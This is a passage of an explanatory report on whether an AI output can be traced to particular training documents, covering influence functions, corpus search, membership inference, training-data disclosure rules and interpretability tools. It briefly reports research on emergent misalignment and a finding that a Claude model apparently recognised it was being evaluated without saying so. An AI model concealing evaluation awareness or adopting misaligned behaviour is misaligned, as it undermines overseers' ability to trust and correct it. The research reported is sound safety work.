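The comparison favours methods of this kind because it measures how strongly a document can change a finished model, which is close to how the bidirectional method chooses its documents. It also counts documents that made the text less probable. Retraining is better evidence, and there too the model's loss on the text rose most when the researchers removed the documents their own method had chosen. However, they tested only four texts, using a small model trained on 2 million tokens of literature.

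Different methods can thus attribute the same output to quite different sources. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over credit, both sides would need to agree on a method before seeing any results.

### What it would take to test a frontier model

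All of these methods need the model's weights to calculate gradients. They also need training documents, and Hohensinner and colleagues point out that researchers can investigate where source material ended up in a model only if developers disclose both. MAGIC also needs the order of the data, the random choices and the training code. Companies such as OpenAI keep nearly all of this private, and work on an open model such as OLMo 2 wouldn't explain a paragraph from ChatGPT.

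Even a developer with all the materials would be limited by computation. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking an entire pretraining corpus for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. They could share the work among 80 questions, but they still had to use a sample. A sample of the same size from a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of containing Smith's paper.

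Testing a paper that is already suspected takes much less computation than searching for an unknown one. The developer would need the slopes for the paragraph and for Smith's paper, an estimate of the curvature, and scores for a few thousand other documents for comparison. Ruis and colleagues estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents. A company could probably afford this for a serious dispute, although the result would have all the uncertainties of EK-FAC.

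It would also cover only part of the model's training. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues both traced influence through pretraining alone, even though the answers they studied came from models that had gone through further training. Current models go through much more further training. And if Smith's idea reached the model secondhand, the corpus might contain no paper to calculate a gradient for.

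## Searching the training text for matching passages

An investigator who has the training corpus can also search its text without using the model's weights. This takes far less computation than calculating gradients, so it works on trillions of tokens. But the search finds documents that resemble the output, and these may have had no effect on it.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its OLMo language models together with all their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all 3.2 billion documents in that data (4.6 trillion tokens) and shows the user which passages match word for word.

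### Word-for-word matches

Reading the whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so the institute sorted it in advance. The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, arranged in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the corpus were just "to be or not to be", the list would be:

| Text from this position onwards | Starts at word |
|---|---|
| be | 6 |
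| be or not to be | 2 |
| not to be | 4 |
| or not to be | 3 |
| to be | 5 |
| to be or not to be | 1 |

To look up "not to worry", the system finds where the phrase would go in the list, between "not to be" and "or not to be". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, since any entry that shared more opening words would sit closer. Here the longest match is "not to". Each comparison rules out half of the remaining list, so about 40 comparisons are enough for trillions of tokens.

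OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. Starting from each word of the answer, it finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the corpus. It ignores runs that lie inside longer ones, and it stops a run at the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run, which gives the lowest numbers to long runs of unusual words. It keeps the lowest-scoring runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
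3. It fetches up to ten passages from the corpus for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It joins overlapping runs into a single highlighted passage, and groups extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with the keyword formula BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer.

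A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the matched document. For example, when OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan presumably took the line from the film of *The Hobbit*, where it is famous, and the model could have learned it from many other pages. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

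Some matches are too ordinary to be much evidence of a source. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, uses the example of a short biography of Celine Dion. One of the matches OLMoTrace found is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from a page about almost any singer, so the survey is too generous in crediting the tool with attributing memorised content. A highlighted passage can also be longer than any real match, because joining overlapping matches can produce a passage that never occurs as a whole in the corpus (*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, 2026).

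The ranking is only moderately helpful. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the results, after checking that it mostly agreed with a human expert. It rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents as relevant, meaning only that they were on the right topic, which is a much lower standard than being the source.

The bigger problem for Smith is again that the ChatGPT paragraph doesn't use her words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on a mild version of this problem, computer code in which someone had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on extracts of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On extracts of more than 15 tokens, it was far worse than a rival method at ranking the true source highly. Each new name split a match into fragments so common that they matched many files. Rewording an argument breaks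 up matches in the same way.

### Searching for reworded ideas

Keyword search works better on reworded text because the shared words don't have to be in the same order. BM25, a keyword search method, gives more weight to rare words, so a few of Smith's distinctive terms might be enough to bring up her paper. The TrackStar study found that BM25 can outperform a gradient method at finding passages that state a particular fact.

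If the paragraph uses none of her terms, the investigator can search by meaning. A neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and its developers train it to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. "A promise made under threat does not bind" and "coerced commitments carry no obligation" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be close. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings a and b is:

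similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The dot has the same meaning as in the influence formula. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Storing embeddings for a whole corpus is feasible. Cutting 15 trillion tokens into 500-token passages gives 30 billion embeddings. With 768 two-byte numbers in each, they would take up about 46 terabytes, roughly as much as the text.

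However, such a search finds passages on the same topic, and dozens of papers may discuss coerced promises. To measure how often the search picks the actual source, researchers need cases where they already know it.

To create such cases for *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and discarded any that seemed to describe something real. They then further trained nine open-weight models, each with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked the models questions about details in the articles and used various methods to rank the documents by how likely each was to support the answer.

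The main score was Recall@10:

Recall@10 = answers with a correct document in the top ten ÷ all answers

The original article and its faithful rewrites all counted as correct. A method got full credit even if it ranked a correct document tenth, behind nine wrong ones. Choosing ten documents at random would score well under 1 per cent.

The collection also included decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer. Li and colleagues asked each question in its original form and in four disguised forms. The table shows the average Recall@10 percentage for the nine models.

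| Form of the question | Best existing search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The first column of results shows the best of eleven search methods for each model and form of question, which makes it a demanding comparison. SteerFuse combines an embedding search with an estimate of whether reading a document would shift the model's internal activity towards the answer. ScoringModel is a small network that Li and colleagues trained on answers with known sources and tested on articles it hadn't trained on.

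The best method raised the average from 37.3 to 52.2, a substantial improvement, but for nearly half the answers it still placed no correct document in the top ten. For indirect questions it failed 82 per cent of the time, though some of those failures may be due to wrong answers from the models.

The conditions were also much easier than they would be in Smith's case. The search covered thousands of documents, not billions. Each question had a source in the collection, and no text outside it contained the invented facts. ScoringModel also learned from examples of answers paired with their true sources, which nobody has for ChatGPT's ordinary training. The test was harder in one way, because the answers were short and a whole paragraph of argument would give a search more text to match.

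Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, "not a definitive causal claim". They knew that the models in their experiment had trained on the articles, but someone who found Smith's paper by searching a library would still have to show that it was in ChatGPT's training corpus.

### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

Membership inference is a way of testing this without seeing the corpus. It relies on the fact that a model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it, so its loss on that text is lower. But a low loss may just mean that the text is easy to predict. The better tests therefore use a reference model, a similar model that hasn't trained on the text:

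membership score = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

A high score suggests that the text was in the tested model's training data. Simpler tests don't use a reference model. One adjusts for how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text, and another uses only the text's least predictable words.

Researchers usually report a test's AUC, which is the probability that a random text from the corpus scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

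Some early studies reported AUC values of around 0.8, but many compared texts in the corpus with texts written after the model was trained. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a classifier can tell two such groups apart without using the language model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by taking both groups from the same sources. They ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion weights, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code.

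Duan and colleagues attributed this partly to the size of the corpora, which models usually go through only about once. They also found that, on average, 39 per cent of the seven-word sequences in arXiv papers from outside the corpus appeared somewhere in it, which blurs the distinction between texts inside and outside. When the researchers changed a few words in texts from the corpus, the tests classed them as outside it, often more confidently than they did texts that were never in it. So even a good membership test for Smith's exact text could miss a lightly edited copy.

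Later researchers asked whether stronger tests would do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 small models to compare each text's loss in models that had trained on it and models that hadn't. Even with 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed under 0.7 in ordinary training conditions. Of the 1,000 texts that one test flagged most confidently, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models. Two tests tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, and one of them was the file-compression test, one of the simplest.

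*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the OLMo 2 experiment with single copies of documents, provides the most careful test. The researchers paired similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to insert and which to hold back. Their reference was the Allen Institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. No real investigator would have such a good reference, and it raised the AUC to 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the held-back documents, the test caught just 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones, and a refined version caught 8.8 per cent.

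Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because its reliability depends on what share of the suspected documents were in the corpus. If half were, 79 per cent of the documents flagged by the basic test would be true cases, but if only one in twenty were, 17 per cent would be.

Testing many documents together works much better, because the small differences add up. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) also concluded in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the tests work only on several documents at once. This is useful to a publisher with thousands of articles, but Smith would need a dozen or more papers, a close reference model, and a similar set of texts that couldn't have been in the corpus, such as unpublished drafts. Detection also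 improves when the training data repeats a paper. With eight copies of each arXiv paper, the basic test caught 79 per cent of them at roughly the same false-alarm rate.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that a paper's presence in the corpus is different from its influence on the model. Training once on an arXiv paper made its tokens about 2.3 per cent more probable, on average, than those of its held-back partner. But the held-back papers' tokens had also become about 4.3 per cent more probable, apparently because the model had trained on the arXiv papers the researchers inserted. Most of the improvement in predicting an inserted paper therefore came from training on other people's papers.

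A text can be detectable even if the model can't readily reproduce it, as with much of *The Da Vinci Code*. Of the 713 texts that Hayes and colleagues correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Neither study measured the effect of one text on a different text that the model wrote later, which is what matters to Smith.

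### Who can run these tests

| Method | What it needs | Can an outsider use it on ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | The whole corpus | No |
| Keyword or embedding search | The corpus, or a substitute such as the public web | Only on a substitute |
| ScoringModel | Candidate documents and many answers with known sources | No |
| Membership inference from losses | The suspected text and the probability of each of its tokens | Only if OpenAI supplies the probabilities |
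| Membership inference from completions | The suspected text and ordinary access to the model | Yes |

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes the last method. The investigator gives the model the opening of a text, collects several continuations, and counts how many word sequences they share with the original text's continuation. This probably works best on texts the model can partly recite, and an obscure paper is unlikely to be one of them.

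Outsiders can run all of these tests on a fully open model, meaning one whose developers release the training data as well as the weights. According to Shi and colleagues, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 provide complete data for every stage of training. The data released for Pythia and GPT-NeoX covers only pretraining. Many other models called open have public weights but secret training data.

For closed models, outsiders depend on what companies disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks developers to name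 the large public datasets they used and the websites that supplied most of their scraped text. Larger companies must list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Developers don't have to list individual works, and the Commission's AI Office won't check whether a particular work was in the corpus.

Smith could learn little from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example. OpenAI gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top band on the form, and names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Where the form asks for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". It also says that it trained the model on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so a full search for Smith's influence would have to cover their training data too.

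Smith could look for her paper in Common Crawl, but finding it there wouldn't show that OpenAI trained on it. OpenAI filters the text before training, and its summary doesn't identify which of the archive's many versions it used. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the Dublin research group AIAL, found that most companies omit the version and that none had named the specific websites it crawled. Compliance has improved in that more summaries are now public. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search in January found only five.

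Enforcement may produce more detail. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic under California's disclosure law also leave out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

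Even a perfect European summary would list websites rather than individual papers. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rights holders who ask whether they scraped a website missing from the list. A company with an index like OLMoTrace's could search for a sentence from Smith's paper in seconds, but neither European nor Californian rules require it to do so.

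## What interpretability methods reveal about where an idea came from

Instead of searching the training text, interpretability researchers study the trained model and try to work out what its internal calculations are doing. Even if they could follow every step ChatGPT took while writing the paragraph, they would trace it back only to the user's prompt and the finished weights, not to Smith's paper. Any influence her paper had came earlier, when training set the weights.

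### Finding features

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the layer's activity. Researchers can study one number, or neuron, at a time by looking at which texts make it large, but single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

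A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers train it to rewrite the activity as a sum of a few entries from a very long list:

activity ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

Each direction is a feature, and for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. Training minimises two things at once:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

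The first term keeps the sum close to the original activity, and the second keeps the number of active features small. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The autoencoder learns features without a list of concepts to look for, so a person or a language model has to label them afterwards by examining the texts that activate them most. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to write each label from six prompts and add "(weak)" to the label's title if the feature was hard to describe. Such a label describes what activates the feature now. A feature labelled "promises made under threat" would respond to Smith's paper if she discussed such promises, but also to an article about them written after the model's training ended.

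Researchers disagree about how much to trust these features. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that the famous examples of superposition were misread and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are, so sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary. A preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, found that roughly 90 per cent of neurons had a single main job, though that figure depends on what counts as one job.

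### One output, traced from start to finish

Features become more useful when researchers can see how one affects another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a way to trace these effects. Language models usually consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each position. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the perceptrons' output using features. The largest versions had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

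When the researchers put these features in place of the perceptrons in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's for about half of the test prompts. That isn't close enough to explain a particular output. For each prompt they studied, they therefore added corrections for the remaining errors and kept the attention patterns fixed, which made the substitute's output identical to the original's. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

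contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The result is an attribution graph, in which arrows run from the prompt through the features to the output. In one example, the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model probably hadn't memorised its acronym. The graph shows these steps:

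1. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for that word.
2. The features for "Digital" activate others that favour a D in the first position of the answer. Those for "Analytics" favour an A in the second, and those for "Group" a G in the third.
3. These letter features activate a feature for "say DAG", and they also make "DAG" more probable directly.
4. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, and to an N at the start of one, make "DAG" more probable too.

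The word "National" hardly affects the output in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which their method took as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention.

A graph can be wrong because the substitute model might reach the same output as the original by a different route. To check for this, the researchers altered features in the original model and found that other features and the output mostly changed as the graph predicted. The graphs are also simplified, because a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers typically removed about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduced the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

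Even a perfect graph would show only how the finished model turned this prompt into this output. It wouldn't show how the model learned that acronyms use first letters, and the training corpus must have contained an enormous number of acronyms. Two different corpora that produced the same weights would also produce the same graph.

Interpretability methods might find a feature for Yang–Mills theory in a model. Activating it might make the names Yang and Mills more probable, because texts about the theory mention them. But the feature doesn't record which of those texts taught the model the theory. Yang and Mills published it first, but the model may have learned it mostly from textbooks and lecture notes.

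### Translating activity into text

Newer tools produce descriptions that people can read without interpreting a graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study, one to describe a piece of the model's activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training favors closer reconstructions, so a description has to contain information about the activity, but nothing in the training directly rewards it for being true. In principle, training could produce wording that the second copy can decode but that misleads a human reader.

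The descriptions grew more informative as training went on, and Anthropic has used them in safety testing. They revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 apparently recognised that it was being evaluated but did not mention it. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. They also found that AI agents given the tool could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing the model's training data.

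This last result shows that an investigator can learn a lot about how training changed a model without learning which documents caused the change. If the tool described ChatGPT's activity during the paragraph as "an argument like Smith's on coercion", that would be a very good lead, because it would show that the model had connected the paragraph with Smith, perhaps because a review article had named her.

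Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It measures how small changes in activity at one layer affect later layers, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that first groups similar activity and discards most of the groups that give poor readings. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present the work as preliminary. The lens might show that the model represented Smith's conclusion before writing the first sentence, but it would not show how the model learned it.

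### Influence on a feature

Some researchers have combined these methods with influence functions. In place of the slopes of the output's loss, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use the slopes of a feature's activity:

influence of d on a feature = (slopes of the feature's activity) · (H⁻¹ × g)

As before, g is the list of slopes for the document d, and H is the curvature table. The formula estimates how much training on d changes the feature's strength on a chosen prompt.

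They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on other subjects. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. They then used Concept Influence to rank the examples by their influence on a direction associated with "evil" answers, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. This reduced the evil behaviour, and it did so more than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

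In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and added stray remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions picked out training examples associated with legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence picked out examples associated with slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which were much closer to what was wrong with the answer.

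Kowal and colleagues also tried two faster methods. The table gives their times for 1,000 examples, excluding the work of estimating the curvature.

| Method | What it measures for each training example | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on one answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the feature | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | How much more the example activates the feature than the model's own answer does | 142 |
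| Vector filter | How much the example activates the feature | 57 |

The vector filter did well when the bad training examples resembled the test questions. On a real set of conversations, it selected 5 per cent of the data. A model trained on that subset followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its score for evil behaviour was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples did not resemble the test questions, as with examples that contained arithmetic mistakes. The filter is a search by meaning that uses the model's activity in place of an embedding, so it finds examples that resemble the concept, whether or not they changed the model.

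*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* fits a simple formula that predicts a model's behaviour from 75 selected features, then estimates how training on a given example would change the formula. This could show that an example made a model rely more on one feature and less on another.

In Smith's case, it is hard to choose which feature to trace. An investigator could take one that was active during the ChatGPT paragraph, such as a feature for promises under threat, and look for the documents that strengthened it. They would probably find many documents about such promises, including Smith's paper. But her paper is distinctive for the order in which it connects several ideas, and there may be no single feature for that order.

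### The documents behind an ability

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) provide the best test of whether part of a model can be traced to its training data. They studied induction heads, small parts of the attention layers that help a model copy patterns. If the text so far contains "Boyd-Graber" and then "Boyd-" again, an induction head makes "Graber" more probable. They calculated the training data's influence on a head using only that head's weights, and only for the period of training in which it formed. They then repeated that period with changes to the data, using four small Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights.

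Removing the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the method found samples that affected how the heads formed. The experiment also covered pretraining, which most tests of influence functions on language models did not.

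However, the heads eventually became about equally strong whichever samples the researchers removed. Even when they randomly blocked 95 per cent of the samples from changing the weights, the heads developed to some extent. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads' formation is a "collective property" of the training data, and that particular samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. The most influential samples would also be strange to credit, since many were repetitive computer markup and one was the letters "Aczg" over and over.

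An induction head is an extreme case because it is useful for almost any text. A head or feature useful only for Smith's subject would depend on far fewer documents. But even a clearly identifiable part of a model may not have a clearly identifiable source.

### When the model learned it

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. By comparing them, an investigator can see roughly when a feature appeared. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If a feature for Smith's argument appeared between two checkpoints, the text from that interval would be a natural place to look. But with 4 million tokens in each batch, 1,000 updates cover as much text as 400,000 papers the length of Smith's. The earlier training also matters, since the model may have needed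 it to understand her argument.

A more ambitious approach uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Bayesian influence functions suit such models because they avoid dividing by the curvature. The researcher generates many slight variations of the weights that still fit the training data reasonably well, and records the losses on the document d and on the output for each:

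influence of d on the output's loss = −covariance (loss on d, loss on the output)

If the loss on a training example d and the loss on the model's output tend to rise and fall together, giving d more weight in training should make the output more probable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applied this method to large language models. The method works at any checkpoint, including those from long before training ends.

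The theory predicts that networks learn in stages and that a document's influence can change sharply between them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tested this on a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The example of a dog improved the network's performance on sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but worsened it once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining the network without the dog showed the same pattern. Leaving the dog out for a short time had the largest effect on the network's losses on other examples when the dog's estimated influence was at its peak.

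They found similar shifts in Pythia language models. The influence of repeated patterns on one another began to grow about 128 updates into training, when the model starts to develop induction heads. This influence peaked after roughly 30,000 updates and then fell.

Methods such as SOURCE add up a document's influence over the whole of training, so a large positive effect and a large negative one could cancel out. The total might be right for the finished model but hide that the document had a large effect earlier in training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) treats each Bayesian score as valid only for its own checkpoint. It compares two versions of a training example at that checkpoint, then checks whether the difference persists at others. In a dispute over credit, both sides would have to agree on whether a paper that helped a model learn a subject still counts if it later had no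 effect.

### Asking the model for its source

The easiest way to look for an idea's source is to ask the model, but it may invent a reference. A model that has learned what references in a field look like can combine a likely surname and year with a title made from the field's usual vocabulary. If it hasn't memorised a real reference that fits, the invented one may be the most probable continuation.

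Even when a model cites a real and relevant paper, the citation doesn't show that the model learned the idea there. Suppose a model learns an argument from Smith's paper, but the copy in the training data lacks her name, and a popular textbook credits the argument to Jones. The model will probably name Jones. If the model never trained on Smith's paper but trained on several bibliographies that describe it, it may name Smith. In both cases, the model gives the name that its training text connects with the argument, much as a person might copy a reference from another paper's list.

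To report a cause, a model would need some access to its own workings, and the evidence that models have this is mixed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion to *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from text about how people add.

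Jack Lindsey got a more encouraging result in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and newer models may do better.

But even perfect introspection of this kind would only detect what is present in the model's activity when it answers, as the inserted pattern was. Smith's paper was present only during training, and what remains of it is a change to the weights. Unless the model also learned where the idea came from, it has nothing to look up. People are better placed because they often remember reading something, though that memory can mislead them.

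### Whether a full explanation would help

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so developers need tools that examine its activity directly. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models have behaved badly. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

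Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks, but the two positions are partly compatible, since a team can think a goal achievable and still have more urgent work. The change has limited bearing on Smith's case, because even a complete explanation of how ChatGPT got from the prompt to the paragraph would take the weights as given. The investigations Lindsey describes often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act, but an investigator of the Smith case needs to know how the weights came about, which requires the training data.

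### How traceable different kinds of idea are

Whether anyone could ever attribute an idea to one source depends mostly on the kind of idea. In the table, an obstacle of principle is one that would remain even with the full corpus and unlimited computing power.

| What the output contains | Could someone trace it to one source? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Long, distinctive text | Usually, if only one source contains it | Access |
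| A rare fact | Often, if only one source states it | Access, then cost |
| A common idea | No, only to a group of sources | Principle |
| A new combination of ideas | Some of the parts, perhaps; the combination only as a probability | Cost and access for the probability; principle for a single output |

Long, distinctive text is the easiest to trace because a coincidental match is very unlikely. If an output contains 50 unusual words in a row and only one document in the corpus has them, a search is nearly enough to identify the source. The search must also cover near-copies and fragments. It is quick with a suitable index, so the obstacle for outsiders is access to the corpus.

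A rare fact can be almost as good. A model can't work out an obscure person's birth date by reasoning, so if it reliably gives the right date, some text must have supplied it. The investigator would search for documents that state the fact in any wording, then estimate their influence or, better, retrain the model without them. Yu and colleagues' best gradient method usually found the right document when only one had taught the model an invented function during fine-tuning. Finding the right document in pretraining data would be harder, and retraining a large model to check one fact would cost far more than the answer is worth to most people.

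More computing power doesn't help trace a common idea, such as supply and demand, because thousands of documents explain it and no single one makes a difference. An investigator can divide the effect among them with a formula such as the Shapley value, but the formula is a chosen rule for sharing credit and doesn't identify a source.

New combinations are the hardest to judge because their parts can be of different kinds. A paragraph might join a rare fact from one paper to a common idea, using a form of argument the model learned from thousands of texts. The fact may be traceable, but the combination has no source in the corpus if no document there joins the parts in that way.

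Smith's case is different because her paper does contain the combination. Suppose it is the only document that does. The developer could retrain ChatGPT without it and compare how often each version produces her sequence of ideas in answer to the same prompt. To tell a rate of 3 per cent from one of 2 per cent with reasonable confidence, the developer would need about 3,800 answers from each version. Generating them would cost little, but retraining is expensive, and the developer would have to do it many times to average out chance differences between runs. If the difference held up, it would be good evidence that Smith's paper had made the model more likely to produce her argument, but it wouldn't show whether this particular paragraph depended on her paper.

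## Models and tools designed to keep track of their sources

Ordinary training keeps no record of sources, so investigators have so far had to reconstruct one. Developers could instead build in a record by labelling the training documents or by keeping each owner's data in its own part of the model. Many products already keep a different kind of partial record, of the web pages they fetch while answering.

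### Teaching a model to cite its training data

To find out whether a model can learn to name its sources, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, created 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Training had two stages:

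1. A model with 1.1 billion weights continued its pretraining on the documents, with the identifier after every sentence.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier.

They then asked the model about the other half. It answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and in 47.3 per cent of those cases its first choice of identifier was right. The surnames may have helped a little, but the figure was still 39.8 per cent with random eight-digit identifiers. But repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document didn't work unless the model first recited the rest of the document.

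Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried this with both real and invented documents, using titles as identifiers. Just adding the title to each document taught the model little, so they had language models write extra training text, a method they call active indexing. Some of this text was questions about a named document, and the rest was questions that required several documents, with answers that cited a title for each claim. The table shows the percentage of correct citations for a model with 7 billion weights.

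| Source of the answers | Title added to each document | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Other web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 |

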